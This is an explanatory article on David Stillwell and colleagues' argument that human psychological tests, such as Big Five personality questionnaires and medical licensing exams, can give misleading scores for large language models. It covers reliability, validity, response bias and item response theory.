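# David Stillwell on giving psychological tests to large language models, and whether the scores are valid

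## Who is David Stillwell, and what makes a psychological test score meaningful?

David Stillwell is a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. His Cambridge Judge Business School staff page lists him as Professor of Computational Social Science, deputy director of the MBA programme and academic director of the Psychometrics Centre. Psychometrics is the science of building psychological tests and checking what their scores mean. Stillwell wrote a popular textbook on it, *Modern Psychometrics*, with John Rust and Michal Kosinski. More recently he has turned to AI. Researchers have given large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) personality questionnaires written for people and reported the results as the models' personalities. With Xiting Wang, Luning Sun and others, Stillwell argues that AI evaluation needs psychometrics but that this use of it can mislead.

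His earlier research began with myPersonality, a Facebook app he built in 2007, the summer after his degree at Nottingham, to let users take real psychometric tests. Over 6 million people took them in five years, and about 40% also shared data from their profiles, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Meet our leading MBA professors* (2023). Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used these data in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013) to estimate personality, intelligence and political views from the pages people had "Liked". Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell then compared computers with friends as judges of personality in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Across 86,220 volunteers, the computer did better, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.49 for friends (0 means no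 relation and 1 a perfect one).

This work inferred traits from what people did online, but it still relied on questionnaires, because the computer learned to predict questionnaire scores. In the abstract of a University of Twente talk, *A zero-item personality test?*, Stillwell asked whether such predictions were reliable, valid and unbiased. By July 2023 he and his colleagues were giving personality tests to AI. He told Cambridge Judge Business School that companies were asking whether the methods that measure human behaviour also work on AI. The answer depends on how those methods work in people.

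### From answers to a score

Extraversion is a construct, a quality that psychologists cannot observe directly and so infer from many responses. Personality researchers mostly use five constructs, the Big Five: extraversion (talkative, energetic), agreeableness (cooperative, altruistic), conscientiousness (responsible, hardworking), neuroticism (anxious, emotionally unstable) and openness (curious, creative). *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which Stillwell co-wrote, describes how psychologists identified these five. They took a vast list of words that describe personality and ran a factor analysis, a technique that looks for groups of variables that rise and fall together. Five factors explained a large share of the variance.

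In a self-report questionnaire, people rate how well statements describe them. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain collection of such statements, and its sample questionnaire has 50 of them, ten for each trait. Respondents rate each item on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". For most extraverted-sounding items, such as "Am the life of the party", "Very Accurate" scores 5 points. "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against extraversion, so "Very Accurate" scores 1 point and "Very Inaccurate" scores 5. A trait's score is the sum of its ten item scores, so it ranges from 10 to 50.

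Reverse-keyed items are there partly to keep people reading. They also limit the effect of response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the item. Someone who picks "Moderately Accurate" fifty times in a row scores 5 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 30 on extraversion, exactly the midpoint, because that scale has five items keyed each way. The other scales are less balanced. On emotional stability (neuroticism reversed), eight of the ten items are reverse-keyed, and the same answers add up to 24, slightly on the neurotic side. On intellect, the IPIP's counterpart of openness, they add up to 34. A habit of agreeing therefore produces a fairly ordinary-looking personality profile.

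A score of 34 means little unless we know how other people score. IPIP advises taking the mean and standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of a sample of people, usually of the same sex and similar age, and treating scores within half a standard deviation of the mean as average. If the sample's mean is 30 and its standard deviation is 8, the average range is 26 to 34. About 38% of people fall in the average range when scores follow a normal distribution. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* advises against ready-made norms, because test users can rarely show that their respondents belong to the population the norms came from. It recommends comparing people with their own group instead. It is unclear what a chatbot's own group would be.

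### Giving the questionnaire to a language model

A language model takes in a stretch of text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. To give it a questionnaire, a researcher has to turn every item into a prompt and every continuation into a rating. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, describe one careful way of doing this. (Luning Sun of the Psychometrics Centre is among the authors. Stillwell is not, though he has advised Serapio-García's doctoral work.)

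Their prompt opens with a persona instruction, which tells the model to answer in a way that matches the description that follows. One description is of a person who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. The prompt then gives a short lead-in such as "Thinking about the statement", the item, and the rating scale with a label for each number. Each prompt contains only one item, so the model's answer to the tenth item cannot depend on the first nine, whereas a person filling in the form remembers the earlier items.

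A researcher can let the model write text and look for a rating in it, which sometimes fails because the text contains no rating. Serapio-García and colleagues instead read off the probabilities that the model assigns to "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5" as the next piece of text, and chose the most probable rating. The two methods can give different answers. If the five probabilities are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20, choosing the most probable rating gives a 4 every time. A model that writes its answer by drawing at random from the same probabilities produces a 4 only 45% of the time.

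Researchers then score the answers as they would a person's, by reversing the reverse-keyed items and adding up. But one model yields only one score per trait, and the statistics psychologists use to check a test need many respondents who differ from one another. Serapio-García and colleagues created these differences through the prompt. They combined 50 short personal descriptions (mentioning ravioli or animal shelters, for example), 5 lead-ins and 5 wordings of the rating scale into 1,250 simulated respondents. Each answered 419 items from several questionnaires, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. This is a sensible solution, but the scores vary because of the descriptions and small changes in wording, whereas scores in a human sample vary because people differ.

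### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of scores. A test can be consistent in several respects, and psychologists check them separately:

- Test-retest reliability: people who take the test twice get similar scores both times. For the openness scale that Kosinski and colleagues used, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.50, so their prediction from Facebook Likes, at 0.43, came close to what the questionnaire itself could do.
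- Internal consistency: the items of one scale agree with each other. Someone who says "Start conversations" is accurate should say "Have little to say" is inaccurate.
- Parallel-forms reliability: two versions of a test, with different items for the same construct, give similar scores. Ten extraversion items on Monday and ten others on Tuesday should rank a class in much the same order.
- Inter-rater reliability: different judges agree. Two friends who rate the same person's extraversion should come out close together.

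Some of these checks need rethinking for a model. If a researcher reads the answer from the option probabilities, the same prompt gives practically the same answer every time, so a perfect test-retest result is uninformative. Rewording the prompt and comparing the answers is a better check.

Internal consistency is the one that most studies report, usually as Cronbach's alpha, because it requires only a single sitting. The formula is

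$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents (the average squared distance from the item's mean) and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If the items have nothing to do with each other, high and low answers cancel out, the variance of the totals is just the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the totals spread out much further than that and alpha approaches 1.

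Take four imaginary people and three extraversion items, with the third already reversed:

| | Am the life of the party | Start conversations | Don't talk a lot (reversed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so

$$\alpha = \frac{3}{2}\left(1 - \frac{5.5}{14.5}\right) \approx 0.93$$

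That is high. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, report that the values researchers accept range from 0.70 to 0.95, and that anything above 0.90 may indicate redundancy, with several items repeating the same question in different words. Alpha also rises with the length of the test. Both effects make alpha easy to overrate. The IPIP figures for people show the effect of length. The ten-item extraversion scale has an alpha of 0.87, and the twenty-item version has 0.91, even though the longer scale's items correlate less with each other on average (0.34 against 0.40).

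### Validity

Now suppose that the four people stop reading. Ana answers 5 to everything, Ben 4, Carla 2 and Dev 1. Suppose also that whoever wrote the scale left out reverse-keyed items, so that all three statements point towards extraversion. Each item then has a variance of 2.5 and the totals have a variance of 22.5, which gives

$$\alpha = \frac{3}{2}\left(1 - \frac{7.5}{22.5}\right) = 1$$

Reliability here is perfect, but the score measures how readily each person agrees, not extraversion. If one reverse-keyed item is put back, the same answers give totals of 11, 10, 8 and 7, with a variance of 2.5, and alpha drops to −3. (Alpha is negative when the covariances between items are negative on average, although textbooks often describe it as a number between 0 and 1.) So when all the items on a scale point the same way, a high alpha is weak evidence that the scale measures the intended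 trait, in people or in anything else.

The agreeable answers lack validity because the test does not measure what it is meant to measure, so nobody should draw conclusions about extraversion from them. Tavakol and Dennick point out that a test must be reliable to be valid, but it can be reliable without being valid. Psychologists build a case for validity from several kinds of evidence rather than a single number, and they call the case as a whole construct validity.

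Part of the case for a test's validity is that it agrees with other tests of the same thing, which is called convergent validity. Serapio-García and colleagues checked this by correlating extraversion scores from the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item questionnaire, with extraversion scores from the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Discriminant validity requires that extraversion on the first questionnaire correlate much less with agreeableness on the second. They asked for an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. Convergent validity is weak evidence without this check, because a respondent who gives flattering answers to everything will look extraverted, agreeable and conscientious on both questionnaires.

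A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate as theory predicts with things outside the test. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, for example, so agreeableness scores should fall as aggression rises. When the outcome comes later, such as job satisfaction years after a personality test, this is called predictive validity. The choice of criterion matters because a respondent's answering habits can affect both scores if the criterion is another questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues used other questionnaires as criteria, including one on aggression. The 2015 paper on computer-based judgments used life outcomes such as substance use and physical health, which are further removed from the personality test.

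A meaningful score also depends on factor structure, which is whether the items group together as the theory predicts. A factor analysis of answers to the 50 IPIP items should find five clusters of about ten items each, with "Like order" in the same cluster as "Follow a schedule" and a different one from "Insult people". If it instead finds one big cluster of desirable statements and another of undesirable ones, there is no basis for adding up ten items and calling the sum "conscientiousness", even if alpha is high.

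Psychologists have decades of evidence of this kind for the well-known human questionnaires, so the people who use them are relaxed about details. According to the IPIP site, researchers may reorder the items or offer three, five or seven response options, because such changes make little difference to the results. That advice is based on experience with people. Reliability and validity are properties of a particular group's scores, and they can change when the group does. This is why Tavakol and Dennick want researchers to compute alpha again each time they give a test, and why Rust and colleagues include equivalence among their psychometric principles, along with reliability, validity and standardization. Equivalence includes measurement invariance, which holds when the same items measure the same construct in the same way in two groups. Psychologists usually worry about it when they take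 a test from one country or language to another.

A language model differs from the original respondents much more than that. People who agree that they are the life of the party are normally judging from parties they have attended, but a model has attended none, and its rating comes from what it learned from text and any role the prompt gave it. Does the evidence of validity that psychologists gathered on people apply to a model, or does someone have to gather new evidence?

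## Why do Stillwell, Wang and Sun say human tests can mislead about AI?

In their 2023 preprint, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang and colleagues argue that someone has to gather new evidence, but they tested no models and analysed no data of their own. Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia initiated the project. Stillwell, a co-author, conceived the idea with Luo, Xie, Wang, Sun and José Hernández-Orallo, who has long worked on AI evaluation. Wang and Liming Jiang, not Stillwell, drafted the early versions. In May 2026, *Communications of the ACM* published a later version that adds a pipeline for carrying out psychometric evaluations of AI.

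Wang and colleagues' worry about human tests is part of a wider worry about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to score AI systems. BIG-Bench, for example, has over 200 tasks, some of them medical, but a general medical assistant will still meet cases that none of them covers. Wang and colleagues therefore want to measure constructs, the abilities or traits that lie behind performance on many tasks. If spatial reasoning lies behind finding a route, recognising a rotated shape and drawing the blueprint of an engine, a good measure of it should help to predict performance on all three. For a system that only has to drive a car, they would just test its driving. Psychologists already have tests of many constructs, so one option is to give those tests to AI systems.

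### Unstable answers

One reason is that a human test may be neither reliable nor valid for a model. People give much the same answers to a personality questionnaire when a researcher rewords it but keeps the meaning. But Wang and colleagues say that a change people would hardly notice, such as reversing the order of the questions, can substantially change a model's answers. They doubt that such answers reflect a personality trait.

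The study they cite for this supports it only weakly. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) gave personality questionnaires to five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. They put the answer options in every possible order (120 orders for five options), sampled three answers for each order, and averaged all 360 answers to score each statement. They took these precautions because other researchers had found that models were sensitive to order and wording. Averaging protects a score from order effects but doesn't measure how large they are, and Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, not the questions.

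Better evidence arrived in 2026. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Because roughly half of the items are reverse-keyed, they could split each respondent's answers into a trait and a response bias. Write $\bar{R}_f$ for the average rating on ordinary items and $\bar{R}_r$ for the average on reverse-keyed items, before anyone reverses the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5,

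$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - 3$$

A person might average 4.2 on neuroticism items like "I worry about things" and 1.8 on reverse-keyed items like "I keep my cool". Their trait estimate would be 4.2 and their bias 0. A model might average 4.2 and 3.8 on the same items, which would give it a trait estimate of 3.2, close to neutral, and a bias of 1. Without the reverse-keyed items, the person and the model would have the same score.

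Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Even a small bias could account for most of the variation if the models hardly differed in personality. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the sample, had a typical bias close to the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The models compare less favorably once Meyer and colleagues remove the noise in individual people's answers. These results are strong evidence against trusting a ranking of models by personality score, but weaker evidence about what a careful researcher could do with one recent model. Sun also co-wrote the Google DeepMind study that adapted human personality questionnaires for language models.

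### Indicators that mean something else

A stable score can also mislead. Psychologists treat processing speed as an indicator of intelligence because people who think quickly tend to have high cognitive ability. Wang and colleagues point out that small language models usually run faster than large ones, but this does not make them more intelligent. An intelligence test that gave points for speed would usually give small models extra points. Repeating the test or averaging over prompts would not help, because the test already measures speed accurately and the mistake is inferring a model's intelligence from it.

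Speed is an easy case, because few evaluators would grade a chatbot's intelligence by it, and any who did could drop that part of the test. Personality items are harder because self-ratings look like a natural indicator of personality. Psychologists have evidence about how people who say they sympathise with others' feelings tend to behave, but a chatbot that gives the same rating may not treat its users sympathetically.

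Wang and colleagues say nobody knows which human constructs a model represents, or whether those constructs affect its behaviour as they affect ours. They recognise that much of the research assumes models may pick up human traits from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from. The uncertainty does not prove that any particular test fails, but it puts the burden of proof on the person who uses the test, as psychologists already do when they translate a questionnaire into another language. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls it an ontological error to read the human trait into a model's score without validating the test on models. Wang and colleagues take a milder view and expect evaluators both to adapt human tests and to write new ones.

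### One person or a population?

If a researcher gives GPT-4 the same questionnaire under a hundred different prompts, it is unclear whether that is one respondent answering a hundred times or a hundred respondents. Psychologists use different statistics in the two cases. Cronbach's alpha, for instance, needs a group of respondents, so anyone who computes it from the hundred sets of answers assumes that they came from a hundred respondents. Wang and colleagues ask whether a persona prompt creates a new person, whether a model is still the same person after further training, and whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to one population.

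They suggest looking at how much a model's scores vary. One person's scores differ only slightly between occasions, for reasons such as mood, whereas scores differ a lot across a population. If a model's scores vary little across settings, a researcher might treat them as one person's repeated answers, and if they vary enough, as a population's. Researchers could use human data to decide how much variation is enough. Suppose extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across people and 3 points across one person's retests. A model whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 across a hundred paraphrased prompts would count as one person. If the standard deviation were 9 across a hundred personas, the personas would count as a population.

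Stillwell, Wang and Sun say that this idea needs more research, and variance alone probably cannot show whether a model resembles one respondent or a population. The researcher partly controls the variance. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), simulated answers varied much less than people's, but they varied more when the prompt contained more personal information and when the temperature was higher. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so raising it can add variance without making one respondent into a population. A model that answered at random could also produce a large variance. In a population, scores differ between people, and the same people score high or low when they retake the test, so a researcher would have to retest each persona.

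In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) used repetition in this way to compare ten models, having each rate over 100,000 words five times on 14 scales, such as morality and arousal. On average, 32.1% of the variance reflected agreement among the models about the words. Another 16.9% came from individual models' consistent deviations on particular words, and the rest was general response bias and noise. This gives some basis for treating different models as different respondents, at least when they rate words. It is not yet known whether these deviations predict anything about a model's behaviour.

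Wang and colleagues also propose multilevel modelling, which estimates how much of the variance comes from the prompt, the persona and the model. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to questions about culture. It compares the spread over ten random repetitions, over 30 wordings of the prompt and between models' averages. If rewording the prompt changes one model's answer by as much as the typical gap between models, comparing models on a single prompt is of little use.

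### What a prompt changes

Some prompts add random error and others shift the score. Suppose a model takes a reasoning test with ten paraphrases of the instructions, and its scores range from 27 to 33 with an average of 30. This spread is a problem of reliability, and averaging over more paraphrases reduces the error. If telling the model to answer as a careful mathematician then raises the average to 36, more averaging will not remove those 6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may have activated a second construct that the test was not meant to measure, which is a problem of validity.

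Alternatively, the plain prompt may have underestimated the model's reasoning, much as a written test would underestimate the vocabulary of a pupil who needed glasses to read the questions. Both explanations predict the same 36, so a researcher would have to check which score better predicts the model's reasoning elsewhere. Wang and colleagues leave open whether evaluators should use typical prompts or the best ones they can find. Typical prompts are surely better for forecasting what users will experience, and the best prompts for finding out what the model can do.

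### A test made for AI

The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose has three stages: identify the constructs, measure them, and validate the test.

Evaluators can identify constructs from theory or from data. Experts starting from theory might notice that models make things up and borrow the psychological concept of confabulation, in which patients with certain neurological conditions produce false memories. They would then have to redefine it for AI and check that it predicts something. Emotional intelligence would also need a new definition, one that leaves out awareness of one's own emotions. To identify constructs from data, evaluators would run many models on many tasks and look for groups of tasks on which the same models do well.

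Measurement then requires items that depend on the chosen construct and little else. A number series, in which the test-taker continues a sequence, mostly measures reasoning. A simulated consultation is closer to real use but also tests other abilities. The last stage, validation, repeats the checks psychologists make on people, with AI systems as the respondents. If a test of communication skills is valid, chatbots with high scores should get better reviews from patients. Researchers who borrow a human questionnaire and report the scores have skipped validation.

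### Scoring with item response theory

Most benchmarks count correct answers, so an easy item is worth as much as a hard one. Wang and colleagues prefer item response theory, which models the chance that a given test-taker gets a given item right. In its two-parameter form,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates test-takers just below that difficulty from those just above it. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

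For example, a model with an ability of 1 might answer two items that each have a discrimination of 1.2. On the item with difficulty 0, the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. On the item with difficulty 2.5, the exponent is 1.8 and the chance is 1/(1 + 6.05), or about 14%. If the discrimination were 0.3, the chances would be 57% and 39%, and the answers would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

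Wang and colleagues say this lets evaluators predict success on new items, compare models that took different tests, and choose each next item to suit the model's estimated ability. Evaluators could also replace items that have leaked into training data and still compare new models with older ones. But to predict success on a new item, they must already know its difficulty, either from other models' answers or from features of the item. To compare models that took different tests, they need something that links the tests. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) describes the usual solution, in which students who sat different exams also answered common questions that put them all on one scale.

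Researchers now use item response theory to evaluate AI. The *Conclusion* of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement reports that the theory's two-parameter model fits benchmark data well, although psychologists developed it for people. The US government's evaluation centre, CAISI, used item response theory to estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest*, a newsletter to which Hernández-Orallo contributes.

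### Does an item work alike for people and models?

Using the same formula for models and people isn't enough to make their scores comparable. An item shows differential item functioning if members of two groups with the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose a person and a model both have an ability of 1, and the hard question above comes from a published exam. The person has a 14% chance of answering correctly. A model whose training data included the answer might have a 95% chance, so its success would be poor evidence of ability. Wang and colleagues propose checking for such items before using a test on both people and AI.

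*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies these checks to models that answered the same questions in different languages. In the average language, 48.3% of the items in a set of school mathematics problems functioned differently than in English, as did 31.8% of the items in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. If translation affects how items function this much, it would be surprising if switching from people to models affected it less.

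Differential item functioning can pick out items that work differently from the rest of the test, but it cannot show that the test as a whole measures the same thing in people and models. To match the two groups on ability, researchers need items that already work alike for both. If nearly every item favours models, the ability estimates will favour them too, and the few fair items will appear to favour people.

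### The doctor who passed the exam

Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to medicine in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Sun wrote the first draft, and Stillwell, Wang and the other co-authors contributed ideas and revisions. They imagine a medical practice that wants to hire a junior doctor called Alex Ivy, or Dr. A.I., who has excellent results in the US licensing exam, and ask whether those results should satisfy the practice.

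Medical exams raise the same problem as processing speed, and people do rely on them. A person who can answer hundreds of medical questions has normally spent years at medical school, seen patients and learned what a doctor must never do, so the exam doesn't have to test all of that. An AI can learn the answers without the rest, and may even have seen the questions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025) says that an AI that passes can still make errors that no doctor with the same score would make.

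Stillwell, Wang and Sun give an example from Japan, where GPT-4 passed the national medical licensing exam. Language models taking the exam sometimes chose options that are off limits in clinical practice, such as euthanasia, which is illegal there. In an overall percentage, that choice counts the same as any other wrong answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better model's overall percentage still wouldn't show which errors it made.

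Stillwell told the business school that benchmark scores may not predict how medical AI will handle a case nobody has seen before, since diseases and treatments change. "Who knows what the next patient will bring in," he said. He thinks medical AI can support patient care, but says "we need stronger evaluation methods" to show where it is reliable, and "we still have a long way to go".

British medical students take a practical assessment as well as a knowledge test, and Sun and colleagues want something similar for AI. To measure empathy, an evaluator could have a chatbot talk to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news, and several raters could judge the conversation. This test has no answer key that could leak into the training data, but the evaluator has to check that the raters agree. Predictions based on construct scores could then guide how people supervise the AI.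 For example, a hospital would accept the AI's output where success was very likely, reject it where failure was likely, and leave borderline cases to a clinician.

This might not have caught the Japanese error. With a single score for medical ability, item response theory predicts that a strong model will get an easy question right, even if euthanasia is among the options. The evaluator would have to think beforehand to measure respect for legal and ethical limits as a separate construct. Sun and colleagues also report no trial in which construct scores predicted clinical mistakes better than exam results did. They make a good case against relying on the exam, but their case for using construct scores instead is more tentative.

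### Can a few constructs explain a model?

All of this assumes that a relatively small number of constructs can explain a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they borrow this assumption from behavioural science. In a footnote they quote the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who wrote that "to deny this faith is to affirm the primary chaos of nature", but the quotation is not evidence that the assumption holds for language models.

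Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and others ran a factor analysis on the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Sun and colleagues report that these factors explained 82% of the variance. That is a large share, but 29 models is a very small sample for a factor analysis, and correlations alone don't show what produces the factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises the possibility that such factors reflect model size rather than ability. If larger models do better at every task, scores on all the tasks will correlate, whatever abilities the tasks require. The paper proposes keeping constructs but including model size in the analysis.

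Even when a study finds only a few dimensions, they may not be the right ones. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) identifies one dominant dimension of difference between 50 models across 45 human questionnaires. This dimension could be a very general trait or, given how much response bias Meyer and colleagues found, a habit of answering in a certain way.

John Rust, who wrote *Modern Psychometrics* with Stillwell and Kosinski, raises a more basic doubt. In *When Intelligence Left the Test*, Rust (2026) writes that classical tests assume an ability exists before the test samples it, and he questions whether that assumption suits an AI that adapts during a conversation. If a model's reasoning depends heavily on what its user said five minutes ago, a single reasoning score will describe it badly, even if there are only a few constructs to measure.

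Wang and colleagues only need construct scores to predict performance on new tasks better than an average benchmark score does, even if the assumption doesn't hold for everything a model does. Researchers can test those predictions directly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a later study, co-written by Stillwell and Sun, that uses ability scales to attempt such predictions.

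## Do human personality questionnaires give reliable and valid scores for language models?

Serapio-García and colleagues report that some models give reliable and valid scores when researchers prompt them carefully. Their study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025. Stillwell is not an author, but Sun and the other authors thank him for helping them get access to Apply Magic Sauce, a tool that estimates personality from text.

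They tested 18 models, the newest being an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They built 1,250 simulated respondents from only 50 short biographies. Each respondent took the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

A scale counted as reliable if Cronbach's alpha and two similar coefficients all reached 0.70. For validity, scores for the same trait on the two Big Five tests had to correlate at 0.60 or more, on top of the 0.40 gap for discriminant validity. Three models illustrate the range of results:

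| | Pass mark | PaLM 62B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha, lowest and highest of the five traits | 0.70 | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Average correlation, same trait on both tests | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Average gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

PaLM 62B had no instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Flan-PaLM 62B, which is the same size but has that training, passed with an average correlation of 0.87 and a gap of 0.41. McDonald's omega, another common measure of reliability, was 1.00 on all five of PaLM 62B's scales, even the two with a negative alpha, so it is risky to rely on one coefficient.

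GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores were reliable but not valid, because its scores for different traits correlated at 0.55 on average. The questionnaire was measuring something the traits had in common, perhaps how favourably each persona came across.

GPT-4o's alphas look better than human, but this is mostly because the test is long. For a scale of $k$ items whose average correlation with each other is $\bar{r}$,

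$$\alpha \approx \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Each trait on the IPIP-NEO has 60 items, so an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.35. When people answer IPIP's twenty-item extraversion scale, the average is 0.34. GPT-4o's personas were therefore about as coherent as people, which is still a good result.

### Fifty roles for one actor

All the differences between these respondents came from the prompts. A correlation of 0.90 means that the prompts that make GPT-4o look extraverted on one questionnaire also make it look extraverted on the other. The study therefore shows how consistently a model can play many people, but not whether it has one fixed character of its own.

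Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that they were using questionnaires to validate other questionnaires, so they also compared the scores with the models' writing. They added adjectives to the biographies at nine levels, from "extremely introverted" through "a bit introverted" to "extremely extraverted", and did the same for the other traits. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four models, including GPT-4o, wrote social media posts from the same 2,250 prompts, and Apply Magic Sauce rated the personality in the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

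The comparison with people makes the models' results look better than they are. The prompt told the model how extraverted to be before both the questionnaire and the posts, so any model that followed instructions would produce matching results. The prompts also covered the extremes as often as the middle, whereas most people are near the middle, and a wider spread of scores tends to raise a correlation. It would be much harder for a questionnaire to detect a trait that the prompt had not specified.

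### Changing the order and the wording

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested how much scores move when the questions stay essentially the same. They gave 25 open models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They put the questions in 250 random orders, and separately used 100 paraphrases of each question. The newest models in these two tests were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. (They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, but only to see what happens when a model reasons before it answers.)

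Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the temperature was zero. Larger models gave more consistent answers than small ones, but reasoning before answering generally made the answers more variable.

If the standard deviation of 0.3 applies to single questions and the errors on eight questions are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√8, or about 0.11, which would hardly matter for most purposes. But the errors may well not be independent, because Tosato and colleagues asked the questions one after another in the same conversation. A model that began with a few enthusiastic answers could keep answering enthusiastically.

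Researchers can avoid the effects of question order by asking each question in a fresh prompt, as Serapio-García's team did. St John's College's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* gives this as an advantage over earlier studies, in which each answer built on the last. Fresh prompts do not remove the effect of paraphrasing the questions, which caused more variation than reordering them in the four largest models that Tosato and colleagues compared. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the lead-in and the phrasing of the request for a rating but never reworded the questionnaire items, so their good results do not rule out a problem with paraphrasing.

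The models' answers varied about as much after Tosato and colleagues replaced items about human life with ones better suited to a language model. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". This suggests that the answers didn't vary mainly because the original questions made no sense for the models.

### Agreeing with everything

A model that gives every item the same answer can look extraverted or introverted depending on how many items are reverse-keyed. Suppose a model rates every statement 4 out of 5 on three ten-item extraversion scales. It scores 40 on a scale with no reverse-keyed items, 30 on a balanced scale like IPIP's, and 20 on a scale where all ten items are reverse-keyed. If people average 30 on each scale with a standard deviation of 8, the model scores as more extraverted than about 89% of people on the first scale, average on the second, and more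 introverted than about 89% on the third.

Real models do something like this. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues reported in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. For each trait, Meyer and colleagues worked out the share of variation due to response bias from a single correlation. Write $\theta$ for a respondent's trait and $b$ for their bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating is about $\theta + b$ on ordinary items and $6 - \theta + b$ on reverse-keyed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, one average goes up as the other goes down. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages go up together. When trait and bias are independent, the correlation between the two averages is

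$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \text{so bias accounts for a share of} \quad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among the 56 models. Bias therefore accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but leaving them out only lowers the 84% to about 80%. Some models leaned towards disagreeing, which is one reason Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias comes from training models to please their users.

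The bias also makes poor scales look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ran from 0.85 to 0.96, normally a sign of high reliability, but on balanced scales the items hardly correlated. Replacing questionnaires with choices between gambles did not help, because a model can also be biased towards the option labelled B.

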